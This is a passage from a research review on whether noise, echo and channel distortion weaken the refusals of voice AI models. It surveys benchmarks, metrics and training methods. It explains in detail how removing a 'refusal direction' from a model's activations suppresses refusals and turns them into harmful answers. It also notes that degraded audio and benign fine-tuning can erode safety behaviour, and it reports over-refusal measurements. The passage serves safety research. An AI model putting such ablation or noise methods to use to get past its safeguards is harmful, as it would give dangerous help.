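The vertical bar means "given that". The first factor describes the model's hearing and the second its judgement. "Understood" means that the model recognized the harmful part of the request. A model that hears "help me for a prescription" has missed that part, so this case doesn't count as "understood". The formula assumes that a model that mishears the harmful part never gives the harmful help by accident, which should be close to true.

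Here is an invented example:

| Condition | Understood | Complies if understood | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 98% | 3% | 2.9% |
| Heavy noise | 15% | 20% | 3.0% |

The totals are almost identical, although the model's judgement is nearly seven times worse in noise. A developer who tracked only the last column would see no problem until the model understood more of the noisy speech. If a better encoder raised understanding in heavy noise to 60% without changing the model's judgement, harmful compliance would rise to 12%.

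The raw refusal rate is misleading in the opposite direction, because it can make safety training appear to collapse in noise. Suppose the model either complies with or refuses every request it understands, and answers misheard requests harmlessly. Its refusal rate then falls from 95% in clean speech to 12% in heavy noise, mostly because it mishears requests.

Raw rates of harmful compliance still support some firm conclusions about a model's judgement, because noise rarely makes speech easier to understand. If harmful compliance rises in noise, judgement must have got worse. If it stays flat, judgement hasn't improved, and it has got worse if the model understood fewer requests. If harmful compliance falls, judgement could have got better or worse.

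Even the second factor can be biased, because the requests that a model understands in heavy noise aren't a random sample. They will tend to be the ones whose harmful word is loud or easy to guess. If those are also the most blatant requests, the model will decline them more readily, and its judgement in noise will look better than it is. The fairest comparison uses only requests that the model understood in both conditions, which can leave very few. In the example, the model would understand about 15 of 100 test requests in noise and comply with three of those.

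### Counting only the requests a model understood

Aloufi and colleagues built this idea into their metrics. A judge model first decides whether each response shows that the speech model understood the request, and responses that fail this check drop out. The judge then puts the rest into four grades: a refusal, a harmless answer without a refusal, a risky answer with warnings, and a plainly harmful answer. The comprehension-conditioned refusal rate is

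refusals of understood requests / all understood requests

Two more rates, one for harmless answers and one for unsafe answers, have the same denominator. The unsafe rate combines the last two grades, on the view that a warning doesn't make harmful instructions safe.

The test used 1,400 unsafe prompts, 100 in each of 14 categories, all in one clean synthetic voice. The table shows averages over the categories for two speech language models.

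| Response to understood requests | Phi-4-multimodal | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 50.0% | 46.2% |
| Harmless answer | 39.6% | 41.9% |
| Unsafe answer | 9.9% | 11.4% |

Phi-4 and Qwen2-Audio each refused only about half the requests, but most of their other responses were harmless. On controversial topics, Phi-4 refused 10% of requests, answered 88% harmlessly and gave unsafe answers to 1%. On drug abuse, Qwen2-Audio refused 49% and gave unsafe answers to 21%. Because topics differ this much, a comparison between acoustic conditions has to use the same mix of topics in each.

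The published percentages imply that Phi-4 understood about 96% of the requests and Qwen2-Audio about 91%. Multiplying these shares by the unsafe rates among understood requests gives overall harmful compliance of about 9.5% and 10.4%, which is not much lower. Counting only understood requests therefore makes little difference in clean speech. It would make a large difference in noise, but Aloufi and colleagues didn't test noise or room acoustics, and they leave more varied acoustic conditions to future work.

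Both models were less safe with speech than with typed text, with safety dropping in relative terms by about 22% for Phi-4 and 31% for Qwen2-Audio. The speech was clean, so noise can't explain the drop. The right baseline for noisy speech is therefore clean speech, because a comparison with typed text would wrongly attribute this gap to noise.

Their comprehension check would also need to change before being used with noisy audio. Under its instructions, the judge accepts an answer that relates to the intent of the question, even a refusal. A model that responded to unintelligible audio with "I can't help with that" could get credit for understanding the request and declining it. A model that misheard "forge" and suggested seeing a doctor might get credit for a harmless answer. Both errors would make the model look safer as the noise got worse. A separate test of what the model heard, such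 as asking it to repeat the request, would avoid this.

The safety grades are less reliable than the comprehension check. A co-author graded 150 responses without seeing the judge's labels. On the 50 from the safety test, the co-author's labels matched the judge's 96% of the time for comprehension but only 68% for safety. A change of a few percentage points in the safety results between acoustic conditions would therefore be hard to trust.

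### What OpenAI observed in GPT-4o

The most direct published evidence on noise is still anecdotal. OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o reports that noise, echoes and poor audio made the model's safety behaviour less robust in tests by OpenAI and more than 100 outside testers. Deliberate and accidental interruptions while the model was speaking had a similar effect.

OpenAI didn't specify whether GPT-4o gave more harmful help when the audio was noisy or just refused less often. More harmful help would show that the model's judgement got worse, but it could also refuse less often because it misheard requests. OpenAI also ran a moderation model on a transcript of the user's speech, so the noise may have weakened that filter instead of GPT-4o's own refusals.

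For the card's scores, OpenAI converted its text tests to synthetic speech. It published two sets of results:

| Score (1 is best) | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding unsafe answers, main results | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Avoiding over-refusal, main results | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Avoiding unsafe answers, appendix | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Avoiding over-refusal, appendix | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Speech did slightly worse than text at avoiding unsafe answers in the main results and slightly better in the appendix, so clean speech was not consistently less safe than text. OpenAI acknowledged that synthetic test speech may miss things that affect the model in real use, including background noise, people talking over each other, and intonation.

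OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o were more encouraging. The company had trained the model on a diverse set of voices so that it would behave the same way for different speakers, and found no variation in refusals across three of its official voices and 27 voice samples from speakers in many countries. Training on diverse voices resembles multi-condition training, with speakers in place of acoustic conditions. But OpenAI published no comparison with a model trained on fewer voices, so this training may not be why refusals were consistent. The result also may not extend to heavy noise, which makes some words inaudible, unlike a change of speaker.

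### Why answer quality is a poor guide to refusals

Two later benchmarks measure both refusals of spoken requests and the effects of poor audio, but in separate tests. This leaves open whether a model that keeps giving good answers in noise can be expected to keep refusing.

*VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024) gave models 520 harmful requests as text and as clean synthetic speech, and counted any response containing a typical refusal phrase as a refusal. The table also shows each model's score, from 1 to 5, for answering ordinary spoken questions.

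| System | Answer quality, speech | Refusal rate, text | Refusal rate, speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade of Whisper and Llama 3.1 | 4.53 | 97% | 98% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 4.78 | not tested | 99% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 3.74 | 97% | 97% |
| DiVA | 3.67 | 99% | 98% |
| LLaMA-Omni | 3.70 | 98% | 11% |
| VITA | 3.38 | 95% | 27% |

DiVA and LLaMA-Omni both use Whisper's encoder and a Llama 3 language model with 8 billion parameters, and they answered ordinary spoken questions about equally well. Both refused nearly all the typed requests, but DiVA refused 98% of the spoken requests and LLaMA-Omni refused 11%. Most of LLaMA-Omni's refusals didn't carry over from text to speech, and mishearing can't account for most of the gap, since LLaMA-Omni evidently understood ordinary speech about as well as DiVA did.

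VITA's result is harder to interpret because the model did no better than chance on spoken multiple-choice questions. It may have failed to refuse some requests because it hadn't understood them. The test also didn't check whether answers without a refusal phrase were harmful.

*VoiceBench* degraded ordinary questions with babble, white noise, reverberation, clipping, lost packets and a filter that imitates distance. It scored the quality of the answers but didn't test the harmful requests under these conditions. The cascade held up best, the models with a Whisper encoder did about as well as one another, and VITA did much worse. These results can't stand in for refusal rates, because DiVA and LLaMA-Omni refuse at very different rates despite having the same answer quality. A 2026 review still describes the benchmark as a test of how listening conditions affect answer quality.

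For *VoiceBench*, volunteers also read 200 questions into their own devices, and the team compared these recordings with synthetic versions. VITA scored 3.21 on synthetic speech and 2.15 on the real recordings, while Qwen2-Audio scored almost the same on both (3.46 and 3.43). The harmful requests were all synthetic, so the benchmark can't show whether refusals differ between real and synthetic speech.

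*AudioTrust* (Li, Shen et al., 2025) tested 14 models with 300 requests for help with illegal activities, spoken in emotional synthetic voices without added noise. It used two judge models, GPT-4o and Qwen3, to grade each response from full compliance to complete refusal, and converted the grades to a percentage. GPT-4o Audio and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99% or more with both judges. OpenS2S scored about 72%.

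*AudioTrust* warns that the open-source models' scores may be inflated because the models randomly fail to recognise some audio. Even without noise, then, a high score may partly reflect a failure to hear requests rather than a judgement that they should be refused. The judges also disagreed sharply about Step-Audio2, which scored 69% with GPT-4o and 99.6% with Qwen3. One possible reason is that an answer to a misheard request is hard to place on a scale from compliance to refusal.

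The benchmark's robustness test used ordinary reasoning questions, with 40 samples for each type of interference. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average scores were:

| Interference | GPT-4o as judge | Qwen3 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| Environmental sounds | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| Varying audio quality | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| Background conversation | 7.1 | 7.5 |
| Several speakers | 5.8 | 7.2 |

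GPT-4o Audio scored nearly perfectly on the illegal requests but only about 5.4 on varying audio quality. Nobody combined the two tests, so it is unclear whether its refusals would also become less reliable when the audio is degraded.

Two other parts of *AudioTrust* do involve refusals with background sound. Models asked to infer personal attributes such as age or ethnicity from recordings with added background audio refused only about 9% of the time. In tests of impersonation with noise and reverberation, five commercial models denied access about 97% of the time. Neither test included clean copies of the same recordings, so the results can't show how the sound affected refusals.

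The gap is probably related to how researchers divide the field. Both *AudioTrust* and the survey by Luo and colleagues treat robustness and safety as separate topics, each with its own tests. *VCB Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese voice assistants, covers changes in the environment, knowledge and instruction following. Like *RSA-Bench*, it does not cover safety.

### Noise, reverberation and channel

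The evidence is uneven across the three kinds of distortion.

| Distortion | Tests of ordinary answers | Evidence on refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | *VoiceBench* and *AudioTrust* | OpenAI's anecdote; no controlled measurement found |
| Reverberation | *VoiceBench* | OpenAI's anecdote about echoes; no controlled measurement found |
| Channel | *VoiceBench* (clipping, lost packets) and *AudioTrust* (audio quality) | OpenAI's anecdote about low-quality audio; no controlled measurement found |

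Some of these entries are weaker than they look. "Echoes" in OpenAI's card could mean room reverberation or the assistant's own voice returning through the microphone. *VoiceBench* imitates a distant speaker only by removing high frequencies. This is closer to a muffled microphone than to a person across a room, whose voice would also arrive with more reverberation and noise.

The three kinds of distortion may well affect refusals differently. A lost packet can delete "forge" and leave the rest of the sentence clear, so the model would confidently answer a harmless-sounding request because it missed a word. Moderate steady noise may alter the whole recording but leave every word recoverable, so any change in refusals would more likely come from the model's judgement than from missed words.

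There is some evidence that audio can change a model's answers even when there is nothing to mishear. In *When Silence Matters*, Li, Lin and Lee (2025) gave speech language models typed questions in arithmetic, science and general knowledge that could be answered from the text alone, and added irrelevant audio. The audio was five seconds of silence, faint artificial noise, or everyday sounds.

Accuracy fell only slightly, but many individual answers changed. On the arithmetic questions, one model got 79.15% right both with no audio and with five seconds of silence, yet about 10% of its answers switched between right and wrong. Except for one family, the models always chose the most probable next word, so random sampling doesn't explain their changed answers. Longer or louder audio changed more answers, and larger models changed fewer answers than smaller ones of the same design.

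Li, Lin and Lee didn't test refusals, and a wrong sum is a different kind of error from harmful compliance. But their results make it plausible that noise can affect judgement directly. They also suggest comparing a model's responses to each request with and without noise, because the overall refusal rate can miss changes. If noise makes a model comply with ten requests it used to refuse, and refuse ten it used to comply with, the rate stays the same.

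In a related test of models that operate software tools on spoken instructions, however, Laskar and colleagues found that performance changed only modestly across the noise levels they tried.

### Asking the speaker to repeat

A voice model that only half-hears a strange request can ask the user to repeat it, as a person on a bad line usually would, instead of refusing or complying. *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* (Ivry, Chang and colleagues, 2026) examines this for assistants that carry out tasks. In its example, a user wants to send a package to fifteen Oak Street, but noise obscures the number. An assistant that hears "fifty" and places the order makes a mistake, while one that asks for the number gets it right after one extra turn.

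They distinguish three effects that a change in the sound can have, and each implies a different standard for refusals:

- If the words are still clear enough, the right response stays the same. A request that the model should decline in a quiet room is one it should decline on a train.
- If a crucial word is missing and the context doesn't supply it, the model should ask. In "help me … a prescription", the missing word could be "forge" or "renew". Refusing risks over-refusal, and answering means guessing.
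- If the added sound changes the meaning, the right response changes too.

*AOR-Bench* tests the last of these with 500 recordings in which background sound makes a harmful-sounding request innocent, for example by revealing an emergency response. Human raters judged 92% of the requests harmful when they heard only the speech, and 95% harmless when they also heard the background. The 12 models still refused between 18% and 66% of the requests. These recordings were clear, and over-refusal could rise further if noise masked the background sound or a denoiser removed it.

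Current models don't reliably ask for clarification when they should. Ivry and colleagues cite the *Pardon?* benchmark, which found that models can answer questions well and still fail to ask for missing essential information. They also cite *WildASR*, which documents recognisers that add words nobody spoke when a recording is clipped or cut short. The resulting sentence looks complete, so a model that relies on the transcript has no cue to ask.

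Ivry and colleagues propose a test that gives the same assistant an original recording and a copy with the key word replaced by silence. An assistant that guesses a missing street number fails even if the guess is right. The same rule would suit refusals, because a model that declines after guessing that the missing word is "forge" is right only by luck. If another speaker had asked for help renewing a prescription, the same guess would have made the model refuse. Ivry and colleagues haven't yet run the test on real assistants, and none of the benchmarks in their overview measures refusals of harmful requests in noise.

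Developers can train a model to ask for clarification or abstain when audio is unintelligible, but asking doesn't show that the model is safe. A model that always asked would never comply with a harmful request, but it would also be useless. Testers therefore have to continue the conversation to the end to see how the model responds once it understands the request.

The invented example from the start of this section shows how much that can matter. In heavy noise, the model understood 15% of harmful requests and complied with 20% of those. Suppose that it asks the speaker to repeat whenever it doesn't understand, and that the speaker tries up to three times in all. If each attempt has the same independent 15% chance, the model understands at least one of them with probability

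1 − 0.85³ ≈ 39%

Harmful compliance over the whole conversation is then 0.39 × 0.20, or about 7.7%. In clean speech it stays at about 3%, because the model nearly always understands the first time. The two conditions looked equally safe after one turn, but after three turns harmful compliance is more than twice as high in noise. Real speakers slow down and speak more clearly when they repeat themselves, which would raise the chance of being understood. It might also restore the model's judgement, but there seems to be no published measurement of that.

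## Where in a voice system the refusal is decided

Noise can weaken a model's judgement only if its effects reach the part of the system that decides whether to refuse. The case for leaving noisy speech out of safety training assumes that good hearing stops those effects earlier. This robust-hearing argument has three steps:

1. A robust encoder turns clean and noisy copies of a request into nearly the same internal representation.
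2. The language model therefore makes the same decision in both cases.
3. For the clean copy, that decision is a refusal, because the model learned to refuse the typed request and treats clear speech much like text.

The third step holds for only some models. GPT-4o's refusals carried over from text to clean speech almost completely, while most of LLaMA-Omni's did not. A model that fails this step needs safety training on speech of any kind, and noise is a secondary problem.

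The first step began as a training goal in speech recognition. *Learning Noise-Invariant Representations for Robust Speech Recognition* (Liang, Huang and Lipton, 2018) proposed that a clean recording and its noisy copy should produce the same representation, not just the same transcript. Training penalised differences between the two in the upper layers of the network. The share of wrong characters fell from 6.5% to 3.3% on the easier of two test sets, and the benefit was larger for kinds of noise the network had not trained on.

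### Decisions based on a transcript

The argument works best for a cascade, where noise can do harm only by changing the words in the transcript.

Even a fairly good recogniser can change the words that matter. Suppose that a request contains three decisive words, that a safety check needs all three, and that the recogniser gets each word wrong independently, with a probability equal to the word error rate (WER). All three survive with probability

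(1 − WER)³

The probability that all of a request's decisive words are transcribed correctly is 0.86 at a word error rate (WER) of 5% and 0.34 at 30%. If a classifier catches 95% of harmful requests in perfect transcripts but misses every request with a damaged decisive word, it would catch about 81% of harmful requests at a WER of 5% and 33% at 30%.

Real errors are not independent. A passing truck tends to cover neighbouring words together, which raises the probability that all three decisive words are recognised correctly. If the three were always right or wrong together, that probability would be 0.95 at an overall WER of 5% and 0.70 at 30%. But decisive words may also be rarer than average and so harder to recognise. If they were wrong twice as often as other words, and their errors were independent, the probability would be 0.73 at 5% and 0.06 at 30%.

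A missed detection does not always lead to harmful compliance. In a plain cascade, the language model answers from the same damaged transcript, so it usually misses the harmful request too. The risk is greater when a developer runs a transcript-based classifier alongside a speech language model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The speech model may pick up a word that the classifier's recogniser missed, and then only its own refusal training can prevent harmful compliance. A second classifier run on the model's written reply would avoid this problem, because noise in the request can't garble the reply.

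### How much a few wrong words cost a safety judge

In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) measured how transcription errors affect safety checks on spoken dialogues. They started with 100 harmless dialogues in synthetic speech. GPT-4o rewrote one turn at a time to make it unsafe, in eight categories and at five levels of severity, producing 24,000 unsafe versions. Human raters who heard a sample recognised 97% of the unsafe dialogues as unsafe.

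Each judge model gave every dialogue a safety score from 0 to 1. Ivry and Watanabe used two measures whose names usually mean something else:

- Sensitivity is how far the average score drops from the safe dialogues to the unsafe ones, at whichever severity level has the smallest drop.
- Specificity is the share of the ten pairs of severity levels that the judge puts in the right order. It does not measure false alarms.

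The table shows the results for a LLaMA model that read only transcripts.

| Transcript | WER on unsafe turns | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| True words | 0% | 0.457 | 0.941 |
| Whisper-Large | 1.95% | 0.282 | 0.924 |
| Whisper-Base | 5.27% | 0.288 | 0.918 |

Even with the stronger recogniser, which got fewer than one word in fifty wrong, sensitivity fell by 38%. The judge ranked the severity levels almost as well as before, but it separated the least detectable level from safe speech much less clearly.

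Ivry and Watanabe suggest that unsafe dialogues contain few safety-relevant words, so a small error can remove the evidence. This probably explains only part of the drop in sensitivity. If a dialogue had three decisive words and errors were independent, the chance of losing at least one would be 6% for Whisper-Large and 15% for Whisper-Base. The actual drops were much larger and almost equal, although Whisper-Base made more than twice as many errors. The recognisers may have made most of their errors on decisive words, or changed the punctuation and the division into turns. Sensitivity would also fall if the judge gave the *safe* dialogues lower scores when it read imperfect transcripts.

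Other judges responded differently. When Gemini 2.5 Flash read only transcripts, its sensitivity fell from 0.08 with the true words to 0.015 with Whisper-Large's, and its specificity fell from 1.0 to 0.4. When it also had the audio, its specificity fell only to 0.8. MiniCPM-o 4.5 did better with Whisper-Large's transcripts than with the true ones (0.226 versus −0.127), which is hard to explain by lost words. Access to audio did not help consistently either. Audio Flamingo 3 scored 0.28 from true transcripts and 0.154 from audio alone, while MERaLiON had its best sensitivity with audio alone. A lower WER doesn't guarantee better detection, so a developer has to test a judge with the recogniser that will supply its transcripts.

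In an earlier study, *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024) found much less harm from transcription errors. They checked automatic transcripts of 1,954 English and Spanish clips and found errors in 21% of them. Correcting the transcripts by hand improved the text classifiers only marginally and barely changed how often they wrongly flagged harmless mentions of social groups, so those mistakes came from the classifiers. Many of the transcription errors presumably didn't affect the offensive words. Detecting offensive language also differs from detecting harmful requests, which can consist entirely of polite words.

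### Do clean and noisy requests look alike inside a speech model?

A speech language model has no written transcript, but it may build something similar. Billa tested this by removing the directions in Ultravox's internal activations that predicted the spoken words. Accuracy at sorting news stories by topic fell from 82.9% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 78.9%. The model clearly needed the text-like information, but it may also have lost the ability to write an answer. The removal continued while the model was answering, and zero is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four topics.

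Billa's results suggest that noise damages a hidden transcript more than a real one, so the hidden transcript may not help the robust-hearing argument. With background babble as loud as the speech, the speech models lost 3.9 to 12.7 percentage points of accuracy on film reviews and common-sense questions, while the strongest cascade lost 0.5 to 4.2 points across the text-based tasks.

Results from Korean point the other way. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) compared the speech model Qwen2.5-Omni with a cascade built on a similar language model. Qwen2.5-Omni answered questions better at every noise level, and its lead was largest at a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of −10 dB. It also led on nearly clean speech, so noise explains only part of the difference. The two studies used different languages, tasks and models, and neither design seems more robust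 in general.

The closest analogy to text-trained refusals comes from *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026). A version of Qwen2.5-Omni was trained on text alone to turn commands into structured instructions, and was then tested on speech at 5 dB. In several examples it recovered the meaning of a command that the cascade's recogniser had garbled, so behaviour learned from text can survive noise. But it also turned a request for rap music into one for rock, getting the general task right and a detail wrong. Such errors matter for refusals because the harm in a request like "help me forge a prescription" lies in a detail.

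Whisper's encoder, which many speech language models use, retains information about background sound, so the first step of the argument is not literally true of it. In *Whisper-AT*, Gong, Khurana and colleagues (2023) trained a simple classifier on the encoder's last layer to identify 50 kinds of everyday sound, such as dog barks and rain. The classifier was right 87% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. Whisper was also the most noise-robust recogniser they tested, so it appears to take the background sound into account rather than discard it. A language model connected to this encoder therefore receives information about the noise along with the words.

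That need not matter, because a large change in a representation can leave a decision untouched. Kovalev and Manocha (2026), in *Quieter Than the Room*, added the same sounds either during speech or in the pauses. At quiet to moderate levels, sounds in the pauses usually changed the encoders' average output more, but did less damage. At 20 dB, continuous sounds raised the WER by 5.6 points during speech and by 0.5 points in pauses. They offer a simple explanation. Suppose that a later stage computes a score from the representation e, using weights w:

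score = w · e + b

If noise changes e by δ, the score changes by w · δ. The change is zero when δ is perpendicular to w, however large δ is.

Similar representations can also lead to different answers. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Modality Gap*, found that models whose internal representations of speech and text were more alike tended to have a smaller performance gap between the two. But Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, found that Qwen2.5-Omni's representations of spoken and typed questions became similar in its middle layers, while its preferences among the possible answers still diverged in the last six layers. On puzzles about who is telling the truth, it got 89.6% right from text and 52.0% from speech. The recordings were clear, so mishearing is unlikely to explain the difference. A measure of overall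 similarity can't settle whether noise affects refusals, because that depends on whether the noise changes the specific features that determine the refusal.

### The refusal direction

One good candidate for such a feature is a direction in a language model's activations, the vectors that represent its input at each layer. As *Minionese* (2026) recounts, Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that this direction largely controls refusal in text models. Removing it suppresses refusals of harmful requests, and adding it makes a model refuse harmless ones.

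Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, looked for this direction in five speech language models. They used 588 harmful requests in 14 categories, each paired with a harmless one on the same subject, all in synthetic speech. The direction at a given layer is

r = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

where each μ is the average activation just before the model starts its reply. Removing the direction means replacing an activation a with a − (a · r)r, then rescaling the result to its original length. For most of the tests, they computed r from some categories of harm and removed it on others.

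To measure the effect, they looked at the first word or word-piece of the reply. Refusals tend to start with openers such as "I'm" or "Sorry", and compliant answers with openers such as "Sure" or "Here". The refusal margin is

G = ln(probability of a refusal opener / probability of a compliance opener)

On harmful requests, Qwen2.5-Omni had an average margin of 6.85, which means a refusal opener was about 940 times as likely as a compliance opener. Removing the direction at layer 16 of the model's 28 layers lowered the margin by 7.10, to −0.25, slightly favouring compliance. Removing random directions had almost no effect.

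The table compares removal at the interface between the audio components and the language model with removal inside the language model.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Change in margin, interface | Change in margin, language model | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 100% | −0.013 | −7.10 | 75% |
| Ultravox | 83% | +0.40 | −7.69 | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 87% | −0.07 | −6.03 | 0% |
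| Voxtral | 60% | −0.004 | −5.56 | 49% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68% | not given | −4.22 | 24% |

(Voxtral and Audio Flamingo 3 refused too few harmful requests to pass the study's safety threshold, and the direction for Audio Flamingo 3 came from the same requests used to test it.)

In all five models, the largest effects were in the middle or later layers of the language model. In Qwen2.5-Omni, removal at layer 8 changed the margin by only −0.10, although a simple test could already separate harmful from harmless requests there almost perfectly. The information that a request is harmful was thus present well before the layers where removing it made a large difference. (Removing the directions from layers 8 to 15 together did lower the margin by 6.01, so the earlier layers may still contribute.)

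Foo and Lee do not conclude that the language model alone computes the refusal. Blanking the encoder's output lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's margin by 4.7, so the audio components matter too. They may carry the relevant information in a form that removing one direction can't disrupt. The last column also shows that a lower margin doesn't always change the reply. DeSTA2.5's margin fell by about 6, but none of its refusals became harmful answers.

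### Do text and speech share it?

Spoken and typed requests largely share a refusal direction in Qwen2.5-Omni. Foo and Lee computed one direction from spoken requests and another from typed versions of them. Removing the text direction while the model processed speech had 99% of the effect of removing the speech direction. Transfer from speech to text was weaker, at 73%, and the cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.76 (1 would mean identical). When they paraphrased the spoken requests so that few words matched, the effect was still 75% as large, so shared wording can't account for most of it.

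This is the best evidence for the third step of the robust-hearing argument, but it comes from one model and clear synthetic speech. The direction may also reflect phrasing, because the harmful requests were natural commands while the harmless ones came from templates. With naturally phrased harmless requests, the effect at layer 16 shrank from −7.10 to −1.79, though it was still far larger than at layer 8.

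In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to make Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio safer by adding vectors computed from spoken requests to the models' activations, but safety got worse. They conclude that speech activations are a poor basis for such corrections, because harmful and safe requests are arranged differently in speech than in text. One of their two vectors pointed from harmful requests towards safe ones, the reverse of Foo and Lee's direction. Adding it should make refusals less likely, so its failure is no evidence against a shared direction. The other vector pointed from requests the model had answered to requests it had refused, and its failure is harder to reconcile with a shared direction. A vector computed from written refusals did increase refusals of harmful speech, which again suggests that refusing depends heavily on what the model learned from text.

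Treating refusal as a single direction is also a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differed. The directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to the directions for refusing requests that were unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Zhao and colleagues, whose work is described in *Minionese*, found separate directions for recognising harm and for refusing. A model can therefore recognise that a request is harmful and still comply, as Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) found in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* after further training on harmless audio.

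### The missing experiment with noisy speech

Together, these results support a weaker version of the robust-hearing argument. Clean and noisy versions of a request need to yield the same words and nearly the same position along the directions that control refusal, but their representations can otherwise differ. If noise changes an activation by δ, its position along a refusal direction r changes by r · δ, and the rest of δ may be harmless.

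A rough calculation suggests that blatant requests have some protection from noise. Removing the whole component along r lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's average margin of 6.85 by 7.10. If the margin falls in proportion, noise would have to remove about 96% of the component before the two kinds of opener became equally likely. But the average is a poor guide to borderline requests, which may start with much smaller margins, and other models may tolerate less loss. Noise could also act on features other than r.

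Nobody appears to have measured r · δ for harmful requests in noise. Zhang and colleagues came closest in *SEE*. The more strongly a recording activated their noise directions, the more the models' answers differed from their answers to clean audio, and agreement with the clean answers fell faster below an SNR of about 10 dB. But the activation and the change in answers both follow the noise level, so their correlation doesn't prove that one caused the other. The tasks also did not include refusals. Foo and Lee tested refusals, but without noise.

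The missing experiment would combine the two approaches. Researchers would take harmful requests and similar harmless ones, make copies with noise, echo and telephone distortion, and keep only the requests that the model repeats correctly from both the clean and degraded audio. They would then compare the position along r, the refusal margin and the full reply between the two versions of each request. If all three stayed about the same, training the encoder for those conditions would probably be enough. If the model repeated the words correctly but complied more often with the degraded versions, the robust-hearing argument would fail for that model.

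A method from Foo and Lee could help find the cause. After removing the refusal direction, they restored each request's original position along it, which recovered 95% of the lost margin. Researchers could similarly set a noisy request's position along the direction to that of its clean copy. If refusals returned, the noise had acted through the refusal direction; otherwise, it had acted elsewhere.

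The full replies are needed because any reply that begins with "I'm" is scored by the margin as leaning towards refusal, even "I'm sorry, I didn't catch that". Part of this error would be visible in the harmless requests, since their margins would rise too. Those requests would also help check whether a shift along r was making the model refuse everything. The background sounds in these tests should be irrelevant to the request, unlike those in *AOR-Bench*, which should change the position along r.

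## Safety training with degraded speech

Developers can train refusals on noisy speech before that experiment is done, and some have already started. The obvious method is to add noise and echo to spoken harmful requests and keep the refusal as the target, as speech researchers keep the transcript. Other researchers disturb a model's internal representations directly, or train the model to abstain when the speech is too unclear. Nearly all of this work assumes that degrading the sound doesn't change the right response, which is a safer assumption for transcripts than for refusals.

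### Noise and echo in NVIDIA's voice model

NVIDIA's *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (September 2026) describes training an open full-duplex model with a streaming speech encoder and a language model of 9 billion parameters. In the main training stage, the model learned to work with speech, mostly from synthetic readings of written text. In fine-tuning, it learned to hold conversations, use software tools and decline harmful requests. Spoken safety data made up about 3.4% of fine-tuning, drawn from roughly 48,000 conversations totaling 1,100 hours.

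NVIDIA altered the sound at random during fine-tuning, much as recogniser developers do in multi-condition training:

| Alteration | Probability |
|---|---|
| Background noise, at an SNR of −30 to 60 dB | 0.5 |
| Room impulse response | 0.8 |
| Microphone response | 0.6 |
| Codec | 0.1 |

Suppose that the four alterations are independent of one another and apply equally to all the spoken data, including the safety conversations. The share of examples that the model hears unaltered is then

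(1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.036

On those assumptions, only 3.6% of the spoken safety examples are unaltered, and the model learns to refuse almost entirely from degraded speech.

Some of that speech is probably inaudible. At −30 dB, the noise has 1,000 times the power of the speech. If NVIDIA draws noise levels evenly from the whole range, the noise is stronger than the speech in one in six examples, and at least 100 times as strong in one in 18. If the target response stays the same in those cases, the model learns to refuse some inaudible requests and answer others.

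The finished model refused all 520 harmful requests in the *VoiceBench* benchmark, while LLaMA-Omni refused only 11%. But those requests are clean synthetic speech, so the result is not direct evidence about noisy speech. Two other full-duplex systems, Freeze-Omni and a cascade called DuplexCascade, also score well on them, at 97.3% and 99.0%. The fine-tuning data also included about 37,000 conversations aimed at *VoiceBench*. If any of them resembled its harmful requests, the perfect score may partly reflect training on similar requests.

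NVIDIA reports no refusal rates in noise, no over-refusal test and no comparison with a model trained without the alterations. It acknowledges that the model has limited robustness to strong noise and reverberation, especially when other people are talking. The model therefore still has trouble recognizing speech in these conditions despite training on degraded speech, and the effect of that training on its decisions about when to refuse is unknown.

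Three training runs could separate the effect of degrading the safety data from the effect of degrading other speech. One would degrade nothing, one would degrade everything except the safety data, and one would degrade everything. If the last two models refused equally well in noise, the safety examples wouldn't need to be degraded, because the model would have learned to handle noise from other speech. Comparing only the first and last runs couldn't show this.

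Developers of separate safety classifiers use similar methods. *Protect* (2025) describes a classifier trained on synthetic speech, some of it mixed with about 50 recordings of background noise such as café chatter, traffic and office ventilation. The SNRs were 5, 10, 15 and 20 dB, so the speech was always stronger than the noise. *AudioGuard* (2026) describes a transcript classifier trained on text with simulated recognition errors. This suits a cascade, but if a simulated error changes "forge" to "for" in a sentence about a prescription and the label stays "unsafe", the classifier learns to flag an innocent sentence.

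### Copying the clean answer

A developer can also use the model's own response to clean speech as the target. In *EchoDistill*, Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a frozen copy of a model the clean recording and a trainable copy the same recording in noise. The trainable copy wrote a response, and training penalised differences between the two copies' predictions for each next word. Training also rewarded agreement, but only when the answer was correct.

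With noise ten times as powerful as the original sound, this raised Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on questions about speech, sounds and music from 59.3% to 62.9%. Accuracy on clean audio rose too, from 76.6% to 77.6%. The gains extended to unfamiliar added noises but not reliably to other kinds of distortion. Similarly, training speech recognisers on several noises did little to prepare them for echoes.

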